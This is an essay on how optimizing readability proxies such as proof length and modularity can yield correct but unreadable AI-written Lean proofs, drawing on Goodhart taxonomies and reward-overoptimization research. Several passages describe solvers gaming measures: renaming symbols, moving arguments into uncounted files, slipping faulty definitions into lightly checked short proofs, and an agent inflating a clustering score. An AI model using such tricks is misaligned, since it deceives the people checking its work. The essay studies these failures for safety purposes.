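# Goodhart effects on readability measures: how a strong solver could make its output short and modular but still unreadable

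## Correct answers that people cannot read

A readability measure is a number that a program can compute from a text, such as its length, and that people use to estimate how well a reader can understand it. An AI system rewarded for scoring well on such a measure may learn to write text that scores well but that nobody can follow. This is an example of a Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a measure weakens or even reverses its link to the goal. Mathematical proofs are convenient for studying the problem because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which leaves only the question of whether people understand it.

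At a workshop in 2023, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described a nightmare in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, "in 1,000,000 lines of code, incomprehensible to humans" (quoted in Macbeth 2025, *Proofs and the tools they use*). The proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with the AI model Claude and posted on 20 November 2026 is 17 million lines long, according to Pagel (2026), *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* Here, the solver is the AI system that produces such a proof, and the reader is the person who has to understand it, or a machine standing in for that person.

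### What a proof checker confirms

A formal proof is a proof in a language so strict that a program can check every step. Lean is one such language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published machine proofs in it. Here is a complete formal proof that 6 is an even number:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem double_even (m : Nat) : IsEven (m + m) := ⟨m, by omega⟩
theorem six_even : IsEven 6 := double_even 3
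```

The first line defines `IsEven n` to mean that there exists a k with n = 2k, where n is a natural number. Lean can always replace the name with its definition, so `IsEven 6` becomes "there exists a k with 6 = 2k". This is called unfolding, and in a large development a reader may have to unfold many layers of definitions to reach basic terms.

The second line is a lemma, an intermediate result that an author proves once and then cites. (Lean's keyword for it is `theorem`, which differs from a lemma only in importance.) It states that m + m is even for every m. The angle brackets hold the proof, which consists of the number k, here m itself, and a reason why m + m equals 2 × m. Instead of writing out that reason, the author uses `omega`, a tactic. A tactic is a command that tells Lean to carry out some reasoning itself, in this case with an algorithm for whole-number arithmetic. Lean's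 small core program then checks what the algorithm found. The third line cites the lemma with m = 3, and Lean works out that 3 + 3 is 6.

Long formal proofs consist of many thousands of these pieces and usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people write and curate.

If the first line said `n ≤ 2 * k` instead of `n = 2 * k`, every number would be "even", since k can be n itself, and Lean would still accept all three lines. Lean checks that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions mean what their author intended. Such mistakes do happen. Macbeth points out that miniF2F, a collection of competition problems that researchers use to test AI provers, misstates a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad. A person can quickly rule out such mistakes when a statement is short and uses only standard definitions,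 but has much more to read when it rests on hundreds of new ones.

A proof with flawless definitions may still teach nobody anything. Terence Tao made this point in *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum that opens with a post by Kevin Buzzard. People who search for a proof try strategies, fail and compare their attempts with earlier work, and some of what they learn shapes how they order and present the argument. A machine's proof can pass every test and still lack these lessons. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman went further in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know such a result to be true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

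### Solvers that know little about people

Theorem proving also interests safety researchers because a system could do it well while knowing very little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked their field to put more work into AI systems without human models, which are internal representations of how people think, judge or react. Their typical example is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would approve of a described outcome.

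Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about the inspectors, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If the AI also models the inspectors, it can drift towards plans that appeal to them but serve passengers worse, which makes their approval weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the material, so that the higher the score, the less it shows about what the student knows.

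Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out the human model does not remove the difficulty completely. When people reject odd-looking plans and then repair the system, they are also selecting, over many rounds, for plans that get past them. But this selection is slow, and Kumar and Garrabrant think it is much weaker than selection inside the system's own optimization.

A bug that flips the sign of the objective, making the system pursue the opposite of what its builders wanted, does more harm when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns puzzles. A good psychological model also makes manipulation easier, because it shows which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. And a system that accurately encodes what people value gives a hostile third party something to threaten.

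The last two reasons depend on the stronger assumption that modelling people's preferences tends to simulate something like a person. Such a simulation might be able to suffer, or might pursue its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think the second danger adds only a little.

They concede that a system without human models is hard to put to good use. If someone built a superb theorem prover, it would be far from obvious how to get from there to a better future. Somebody would have to turn useful work into exact tasks that do not mention people, and exact specifications usually omit things that people care about. They also make the smaller concessions that even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. They do not present their case as decisive.

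The solvers of 2026 are language models, and Kumar and Garrabrant say that training on human-written text makes human models likely. Their argument therefore applies to systems without human models that somebody might choose to build. Readability matters a great deal to that choice, because people still have to read the results of a prover that knows nothing about them.

### Why ratings of clarity bring the human model back

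The obvious way to get readable proofs from a solver is to train it on readers' judgments. Mathematicians rate a few thousand proofs for clarity, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the solver earns reward for proofs with a high predicted rating.

Rewarding the solver with predicted ratings defeats the purpose if the solver is supposed to know little about people. The rating predictor is a human model, nearly the same as the approval predictor that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, and each reward gives the solver a little more information about what people find convincing. This also weakens the audit, because people would later inspect the solver's proofs with the same sense of clarity that the training had targeted. Formal proof limits the damage because the checker still guarantees the steps, but it does not guarantee the definitions. A solver that has learned what feels clear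 to people could surround the faulty `IsEven` with such natural names and comments that no one questions the `≤`.

What remains are quantities that a program can compute from the output alone. Three of them matter most.

Length is the number of lines, characters or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The example above is three lines long.

Modularity is the degree to which an output divides into parts that a person can understand and use separately. No program measures this directly, so in practice programs use proxies such as the number of lemmas, the length of each and how often later steps cite them.

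Description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to specify an object in a fixed language. The count includes definitions as well as the text that uses them, and it depends heavily on the language. Citing Mathlib and `omega` takes a few symbols if the language already includes them; otherwise, the count also covers everything they rely on.

These measures can conflict even on three lines of Lean. The third line could prove directly that 6 is even, by supplying k = 3 and letting Lean do the multiplication. The lemma would then be unnecessary, and removing it would make the proof shorter but less modular. The description length is lower without the lemma if it is used only once, but may be lower with it if enough later theorems cite it.

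None of the three is wholly free of human models, because their designers choose them with readers in mind and Mathlib reflects what mathematicians have found worth naming. But a fixed formula carries far less information about people than a new human judgment of each proof.

### Two causes of unreadable output

A solver's output can be unreadable for two different reasons. Perhaps nobody rewarded readability. Or perhaps somebody rewarded a proxy for it so strongly that the solver found ways to raise the score without helping the reader.

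Macbeth's talk, from April 2025, documents the first cause well. She took Lean proofs from recent AI papers, without naming the systems, and set her own versions beside them. One problem, from the 1987 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, asks about whole numbers x and y that satisfy an equation. Her cleaned-up proof shows that the equation forces y² to be at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then has Lean try the 45 cases. Her whole explanation for another problem was that the equation is linear after clearing denominators. Much of what the AI systems had written around these ideas was irrelevant. Macbeth thought that the models had not learned how much their own tactics could do, and that their developers trained them only to produce proofs, so they were "not rewarded for producing short or 'good' proofs".

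She expected that AI systems could remove the obvious clutter with a little effort. But a trimmed proof can still be hard to read, since any statement has many proofs and some are easier to understand than others. She prefers proofs with few steps, each of which uses a standard algorithm for a precisely limited task, and she describes this style as hard for people to write but easy for them to read. Her proof for a 1990 competition problem has two steps, clearing the denominators and then running a standard algorithm for polynomial equations. She had seen few AI proofs like it, and she wondered whether anyone could reward AI systems for such patterns. That reward would need a measure that can recognize them.

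The second illustration is much larger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired ones. They considered that many repairs normal for research mathematics, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

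The proofs held up fairly well on correctness, but some mathematicians found them hard to read. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which collected mathematicians' first impressions, Henry Wilton wrote after a cursory look that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". He expected to need months to check and digest the ones that interested him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Seven weeks after the release, Letovsky (2026) still reported a concern in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that the proofs give no insight.

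These are early impressions, a few of them second-hand, and they differ. Roman Sauer recognized his own trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with another in two of the solutions, which he called "deeply creative". So a specialist could see the idea in at least some of the papers. The reactions suggest that the papers vary in clarity, as one would expect if nothing in the process pushed towards it. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is consistent with this explanation. It mentions no reward for good writing and lists "mathematical exposition" among the things to improve in future releases.

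The second cause would arise if OpenAI or anyone else answered these complaints by rewarding the next solver for short proofs. In the three-line example, the solver could rename `IsEven` to `E` and `double_even` to `d`, which would shorten the proof but remove the only hints the text gives the reader. In the thread where Tao wrote, Joseph Myers imagined a subtler case. An AI writes a thousand proofs on top of awkward definitions, then polishes each one until it is good Lean on its own. It never notices that the same inconvenience recurs across many of the proofs, which a person would take as a reason to change the definitions.

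If a solver's output is unreadable because nobody rewarded readability, rewarding even a crude measure of it will probably help, because there is so much clutter to remove. But if developers have already rewarded a measure too hard, rewarding it more makes the output less readable. A cluttered proof from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what a strong solver will write once its developers start to reward tidiness.

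### What counts as readable

Testing whether a measure still tracks readability requires a definition of readability that does not depend on the measure. An output is readable if a competent reader can, in reasonable time, restate its argument, find an error planted in it, and reuse its ideas.

A competent reader is someone with the usual training for the subject, so a number theory paper is not unreadable just because a chemist cannot follow it. Reasonable time means about as long as that reader would need for a human-written work of similar depth. Lee notes that some technical papers take years to review, so Wilton's months of work on more than a dozen major problems would not by themselves make those papers unreadable.

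Restating means giving the reasons in other words, which a reader who merely trusts the certificate cannot do. The planted error guards against prose that feels clear but isn't. The checker already catches faulty steps in a formal proof, so the error has to go in a definition, the theorem statement or the accompanying explanation, whose meaning the checker does not verify. The `≤` in `IsEven` is such an error.

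Mathematicians seem to want reuse most. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do "all sorts of new things" with them. Reuse is also the hardest of the three to achieve. A reader may follow every line and catch the planted error but still not know how to attack the next problem. Someone who only needs to rely on a theorem can accept that, provided the statement is right, but it is the main loss for a mathematician who hopes to learn from the proof.

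## Why shorter and better organized output is usually easier to read

People can hold only so much of an argument in mind at once, and long or repetitive text fills that capacity with material that adds no new ideas. This is the ordinary reason for preferring short, well-divided proofs. A more ambitious argument is that understanding is a kind of compression, and that people understand something once they have a short description from which the rest follows.

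### Proof size relative to a shared library

Letovsky came to this view through software. In the 1980s, for a doctorate in AI, he built a system that searched a program for patterns from a library and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. He hoped the rewritten program would be shorter, and easier to understand because it consisted of ideas people already knew.

He now proposes a similar criterion for proofs, their size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof about groups doesn't need to define a group, because Mathlib already does. A mathematician learned the definition years ago, so leaving it out doesn't make the proof harder to read.

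A proof also gets shorter when its author states a repeated argument once and then cites it. Suppose a proof uses the fact that m + m is even in fifty places. Proving it each time in twenty symbols takes 1,000 symbols, while stating `double_even` once in forty symbols and citing it fifty times at two symbols each takes 140. The reader also has one argument to check instead of fifty. Letovsky raises the possibility that AI systems make proofs larger and harder to understand because they fail to introduce such definitions.

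*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, using proof terms, the fully spelled-out objects that Lean's core program checks. It estimates how much shorter each proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it, and how much of that reduction the proof already achieves. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible reduction and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures are 86% and 55%, so tactics account for only part of the gap.

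Aryal also found that intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Such claims can still help readers follow a proof, and Aryal did not test whether they do. But the results fit Letovsky's suspicion that a lot of repetition remains in machine proofs.

Letovsky knows that many people doubt that size alone determines readability. He allows that other criteria may exist, but replies that the usual candidates, such as elegance, symmetry and abstraction, often make a proof smaller too. He offers no measurements of his own. He also admits that he has used "comprehensibility" and "insightfulness" interchangeably and that they may be worth separating.

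### How names compress mathematics

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) model the compression view mathematically in *Compression is all you need*. They propose that the mathematics people discover and value is the small part of all valid deductions that definitions and theorems can compress.

Their basic example is the way we write numbers. With only the symbol 1, writing 999 takes 999 symbols. If we add names for ten and a hundred, it takes 27, because 999 is nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. In general, any number up to r needs at most nine symbols for each of its digits, and the number of names we need grows only with the logarithm of r. The range of numbers we can write briefly therefore grows exponentially with the number of names.

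The trick works because the order of the ones doesn't matter. When order does matter, as in strings of letters, there are far too many strings for a modest number of names to shorten them all. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially with the length, names can shorten the hardest strings by at most a constant factor. They expect large parts of formal deduction to be hard to compress too. For example, proving that no assignment of true and false satisfies a complicated logical formula may require checking nearly every case, whatever definitions are used.

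They then asked which of the two models real mathematics resembles, using a copy of Mathlib from October 2025 with about 464,000 entries. They measured three quantities for each entry:

- Wrapped length is the number of tokens in the entry as its author wrote it, with all the names left in.
- Unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after complete unfolding. An entry that uses a ten-symbol definition twice and a five-symbol definition once has an unwrapped length of 25.
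- Depth is the number of layers of names between the entry and the basic terms.

The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens up to a depth of about 300. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, and the largest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, is about 10^104 symbols long when unwrapped. Both patterns match the model based on written numbers and conflict with the model based on strings. For a reader who knows the names, then, a theorem hundreds of layers up is about as long as one near the foundations, even though nobody could read it unwrapped.

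These are facts about how people write mathematics, and Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that they partly reflect Lean's design and the habits of Mathlib's contributors. They still suggest compression as a guide for AI systems that explore mathematics. One of their compression scores is the ratio of unwrapped to wrapped length, and another is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, make a similar proposal because they think compressible developments are the most likely to be "fruitful and explicable".

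Aksenov and colleagues warn that the second score can be gamed, since logicians can construct theorems that have very short statements and very long proofs but would interest few people. They left the comparison with human judgment to future work.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, has since made part of that comparison. Mathlib's contributors often list the main results at the top of a file, and Gangloff tested what distinguishes the 3,205 listed theorems from the rest. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same subfield, the ratio of proof length to statement length ranks the listed one higher 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted combination of features of the statement, the proof and what the proof depends on reaches 78.3%. Compression is therefore some evidence of what mathematicians value, but no single feature did as well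 as the combination. Gangloff studied interest rather than readability, but I see no reason to expect readability to be simpler.

### Evidence from learners

The best-known evidence that people find compressible things easier to learn comes from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000), which reported experiments with drawings of amoebas. The amoebas differed in features that each had two possible values, such as the shape and size of their nuclei. For each invented species, participants saw every member and every non-member on a screen for ten to twenty seconds. They then saw the amoebas one at a time, in random order, and pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species.

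Feldman tested 215 people on all 41 logically distinct kinds of species that are possible with three or four features and two to four amoebas in the smaller group. He based his prediction on Boolean complexity, which is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest logical rule that picks out the species. If the members are "large and dark, or large and pale", the shortest rule is "large", so the complexity is 1. If they are "large and dark, or small and pale", no shorter rule exists, so the complexity is 4.

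Accuracy fell steadily as the shortest rule grew longer. One family of six kinds came from a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. The shortest rules for the six kinds have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and the 1961 study had found the same order of difficulty, with the three of length 6 about equally hard.

Across all the species, rule length and whether the smaller or larger group counted as the members together explained half of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.50). People did better when the smaller group counted as the members. Within single families, rule length explained between 37% and 98% of the variation.

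This is a strong result for such a simple formula. But Feldman notes that much of the unexplained variation lay in the species with four features. Even those are tiny compared with an ordinary mathematical definition. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the experiments, Chater (2000) called the result important in its restricted domain and asked how far it would generalize.

Later studies extended it to sequences. *The language of geometry* found that the length of the shortest expression that generates a spatial sequence closely predicted educated adults' average error rates. The researchers needed a smaller set of instructions to describe the performance of children and of the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon. In five experiments with sequences of sounds and images, *A theory of memory for binary sequences* found that the length of the shortest description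 in a small formal language predicted both how complex people judged a sequence to be and how well they noticed a wrong item in it.

The smaller instruction set for some groups suggests that a description has to be short in a language the person knows. This agrees with Letovsky's condition that the library be shared. A proof that is short only because it relies on definitions its reader has never seen would not have the same benefit.

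There is a larger gap between these experiments and a reward for short proofs. Feldman's participants saw pictures and never read a rule, so he varied how complicated the species was, not the length of a text about it. His results support the claim that simple ideas are easier to learn than complicated ones. They support preferring the shorter of two proofs only if it is shorter because its argument is simpler.

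### Comparing written proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares proofs as texts. For its benchmark, ProofRank, 13 leading language models wrote solutions to 382 competition problems in ordinary mathematical prose. The benchmark compares two models only on problems that both solved, and converts most of the comparisons into chess-style ratings. On this scale, a model rated 400 points above another wins about 73% of their comparisons.

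Conciseness is the measure closest to length. A language model rewrites each proof as briefly as it can while keeping the argument complete, and the score depends on how many times longer the original was than the rewrite. For computational ease, a model compares two proofs of the same problem and picks the one that relies less on tedious calculation. Cognitive simplicity is measured the same way, except that the model picks the proof with more accessible techniques.

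The other two measures describe a model's range more than any single proof. For diversity, each model solves a problem four times, another model groups the solutions by technique, and the score reflects how varied the solutions are. For adaptivity, the prompt names a technique, and the score is the share of attempts that produce a correct proof with it.

All five rely on a language model somewhere, so they are less like a plain count of symbols than you would expect from their names. The ones that judge ease and simplicity are in effect models of human taste, so using them has some of the same problems as training on clarity ratings.

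The models differed greatly in conciseness. Proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro were on average 1.4 times as long as their rewritten versions, while proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were 3.5 times as long. Petrov and colleagues found that the Gemini proofs frequently restated the goal, spelled out steps in great detail and repeated the result at the end. The models were much closer in cognitive simplicity, where the best would beat the worst in only 65% of comparisons. Apart from adaptivity, the measures correlated only weakly with accuracy (between 0.2 and 0.4), so a developer who rewards only correct answers should not expect clear writing as a result.

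To check the measures, the team had people compare pairs of proofs. The automatic judge's choices matched theirs 85% of the time on cognitive simplicity and 82% on computational ease, about as often as the people agreed with each other. Conciseness was much harder to judge, and two people agreed on it only 58% of the time because different proofs were wordy in different ways. The rewriting score matched people's choices 60% of the time, which is about as good as that level of disagreement allows.

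Preferring the proof with fewer words agreed with people only 42% of the time. Petrov and colleagues point out that a proof can be long because its approach is hard, not because it is padded. So even among ordinary proofs, raw length is a poor guide, and a better measure is how much longer a proof is than it needs to be. Letovsky also measures size relative to a nonzero baseline.

Petrov and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt that pushed a single measure up or down, and reran the benchmark on 11 of the models. This table gives the median change for each instruction, with accuracy in percentage points:

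| Instruction | Change in rating | Change in accuracy | Worst change in accuracy for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | +1114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |
| Somewhat shorter | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Easier techniques | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Harder techniques | −262 | −1.1 | −11.8 |

Nearly every model moved in the requested direction. Asking for several methods in one answer raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39 but lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points. Brevity lowered accuracy because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model under the neutral prompt, had the largest loss in the table, 31.7 points.

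Incorrect proofs can score very well on these measures. When the team dropped the requirement that proofs be correct, Step 3.5 Flash, which solves only about a third of the problems, gained between 142 and 326 rating points on the four remaining measures. Its wrong solutions were often simple, brief, high-level arguments. In formal mathematics, Lean rejects incomplete proofs, so a solver pushed to be brief cannot leave out a step that Lean needs and has to save symbols elsewhere.

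All of this evidence comes from output that nobody had pushed to an extreme score. Mathlib's contributors wrote for their colleagues, and Feldman's computer assigned features to his species at random. The strongest pressure in ProofRank was an instruction in a prompt. The team scored the resulting proofs with the same automatic measures, so the gains show that models can raise the scores on request but not that readers found the proofs easier. The evidence shows only a correlation within the ordinary range of scores. That is weak evidence about the shortest of ten thousand candidate proofs, which may score well because of tricks that ordinary writers never use.

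## How optimizing a measure breaks its link to the goal

Suppose a solver writes ten thousand correct proofs of one theorem and a program keeps the shortest. This selection weakens the link between length and readability even if the solver has no information that length is being measured. How much the link weakens depends on what the ten thousand proofs are like.

### Four ways the link can break

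*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects by mechanism. The simplest, the regressional effect, comes from noise in the measure. A proof may be short because its argument is simple or because Mathlib happens to contain exactly the lemma it needs. Among many proofs written without gaming the measure, the shortest usually has both advantages, so it is less readable than its length suggests. This happens with any inexact measure and requires no skill from the solver.

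An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches scores so unusual that the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among proofs of fifty to five hundred lines, the shorter ones may well be clearer. A three-line proof of the same theorem probably breaks that trend, because all of its reasoning is likely done by a tactic that searches through thousands of cases. A weak solver rarely produces such a proof, but a strong solver can, and so can a mediocre one if it is sampled a very large number of times.

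In ordinary writing, short proofs are often clear because both qualities have a common cause, an author who understands the argument. A script that deletes the comments and cuts every name to one letter makes a proof shorter but no clearer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a causal effect, because someone changes the measured quantity directly instead of choosing among existing outputs. One of their examples is a teacher who alters test scores. The script can be ten lines long, so this effect doesn't require a capable solver.

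An adversarial effect needs a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them for the reward. Similarly, a solver rewarded for short proofs could move its argument into a file whose length isn't counted. Worse, if developers read only the long proofs closely, a solver with some other aim could put a faulty definition into a short one. To do this, the solver would have to be able to predict how people will use the score, which requires something like a model of humans.

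### The best of ten thousand

Suppose true readability follows a standard normal distribution across proofs, so an average proof has readability 0 and about two thirds of proofs lie between −1 and 1. The score is readability plus independent standard normal noise, and the program has access only to the score.

Because readability and noise vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the real quantity's average share of the score equals its variance divided by the total variance. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.85, so the best score averages about 1.41 × 3.85 ≈ 5.4, and the expected readability of the proof with that score is about 2.7.

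| Candidates compared | Best score | Expected readability of the winner | Expected readability if the program could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Taken at face value, the score of 5.4 would mean a proof so clear that only about one in forty million matches it. About one in three hundred proofs matches a readability of 2.7. That is still a very good proof, and comparing more candidates continues to help, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If the noise had three times the standard deviation, the winner's expected readability would be 1.2, still better than average. Purely regressional effects like this make the winner less readable than its score suggests, but they do no harm.

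Selecting outputs with very high scores may not improve quality if the noise in the scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if such noise is independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. If the tail of the noise instead falls faster than every exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

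A score can be modeled as quality plus noise. If the two are independent standard normal variables, a score of 10 is billions of times more likely to come from 5 and 5 than from 0 and 10. If the noise is heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous noise value than from fairly large values of both, so it gives almost no information about quality.

The example gives a similar result if one candidate in a thousand uses a trick that adds 50 points to the score without changing readability. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten use the trick and outscore all the others. The winner is then the best of those ten, and its expected readability is 1.1 instead of 2.7. If the tricks also differ greatly in how many points they add, the candidate with the largest trick wins however readable its proof is, and expected readability drops to about 0. If every trick adds 50 points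 but also makes the proof 5 points less readable, the winner's expected readability is about −3.9, far worse than that of a proof picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw the same distinction between the weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and the strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

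### Why proof length is closer to the bad case

A score for shortness has a ceiling, because no proof has fewer than zero symbols, so strictly speaking it cannot be heavy-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues note that every real scoring system has a ceiling, and they treat scores as heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. The ceiling's distance from the usual range of scores therefore matters more than its existence.

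Suppose the honest proofs of a theorem run from 700 to 1,400 lines, but a trick, such as a single call to a powerful search tactic, proves it in 7. The honest proofs differ in length by at most a factor of two, while the trick is a hundred times shorter than the shortest of them. Lean accepts the 7-line proof because it is correct, and no honest proof, however simple, could compete with it on length.

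The trick also breaks the assumption that noise is independent of readability, since it removes text that a reader would have learned from. Kwa and colleagues show that this assumption matters even when the tails are light. In their counterexample, the measure is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average quality. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from outputs of near-average quality, even though the measure is unbiased at every level of quality.

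*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem with a measure of structure. An AI agent that was improving a hierarchy of clusters found it could raise the coherence score simply by making more and finer clusters. The deep levels collapsed into clusters of one item each, and people could not use the hierarchy. The score rose because a cluster with one item is perfectly coherent, just as a lemma with one step is perfectly easy to check. The team limited the number of levels and added another usability measure, but in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations the agent never met all three usability criteria at once.

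Learned measures seem to behave better in this respect. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains, and only in text that the chat model would almost never write. A line count has nothing comparable to smooth out its extremes. But earlier experiments had already shown that even light tails did not protect reward models completely.

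### The curves for over-optimized reward models

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how real quality changes as optimization pressure increases, but collecting enough human judgments was too expensive. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, either by keeping the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model towards higher reward.

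The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. Two formulas describe the gold reward R well:

- for the best of n answers, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.2 for n = 10,000. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the losses build up. With the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

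They attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the two scores to regressional effects and the later decline mostly to extremal ones. Noise alone would leave the curve rising, as in the worked example. They suggest that length could cause the decline, because a reward model may learn that length is good in itself if longer answers are always better in its training data. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Kwa and colleagues think these reward models' errors depended on quality, which would explain the decline even if the errors were not heavy-tailed.

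The effect of a more capable solver is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 6.9-billion-parameter model that over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. It also cites a finding that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards, scoring higher on the stand-in and lower on the real goal. I would give this last finding more weight for proofs, where the danger lies in rare tricks that a weak solver never finds. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could manipulate the measure, which they considered their own models too weak to do.

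*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not fix the over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, with diminishing returns. It also reports that evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to exploit, so using a reasoning model as the reader may not make a readability measure harder to exploit.

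The amount of comparison data limits how much optimization can improve real quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among options whose quality is normally distributed, using M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the gain in real quality is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a K of about log(pM), further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

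They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew with the square root of log M, and this fit explained at least 95% of the variation in nearly every setting. For the smallest reward model, however, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

Adding data therefore increases safety very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 38%. A learned measure of clarity can at least improve this way, but a line count isn't trained on data, so having people rate more proofs doesn't reduce its errors.

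### When a stand-in reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when developers can optimize a stand-in reward without any risk. They compare policies, which are rules that set the solver's probability of taking each action in each situation. A stand-in is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the stand-in but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, increasing the stand-in reward can never lower the true reward.

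Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including randomized ones. If the true reward is not constant, an unhackable stand-in on that set must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

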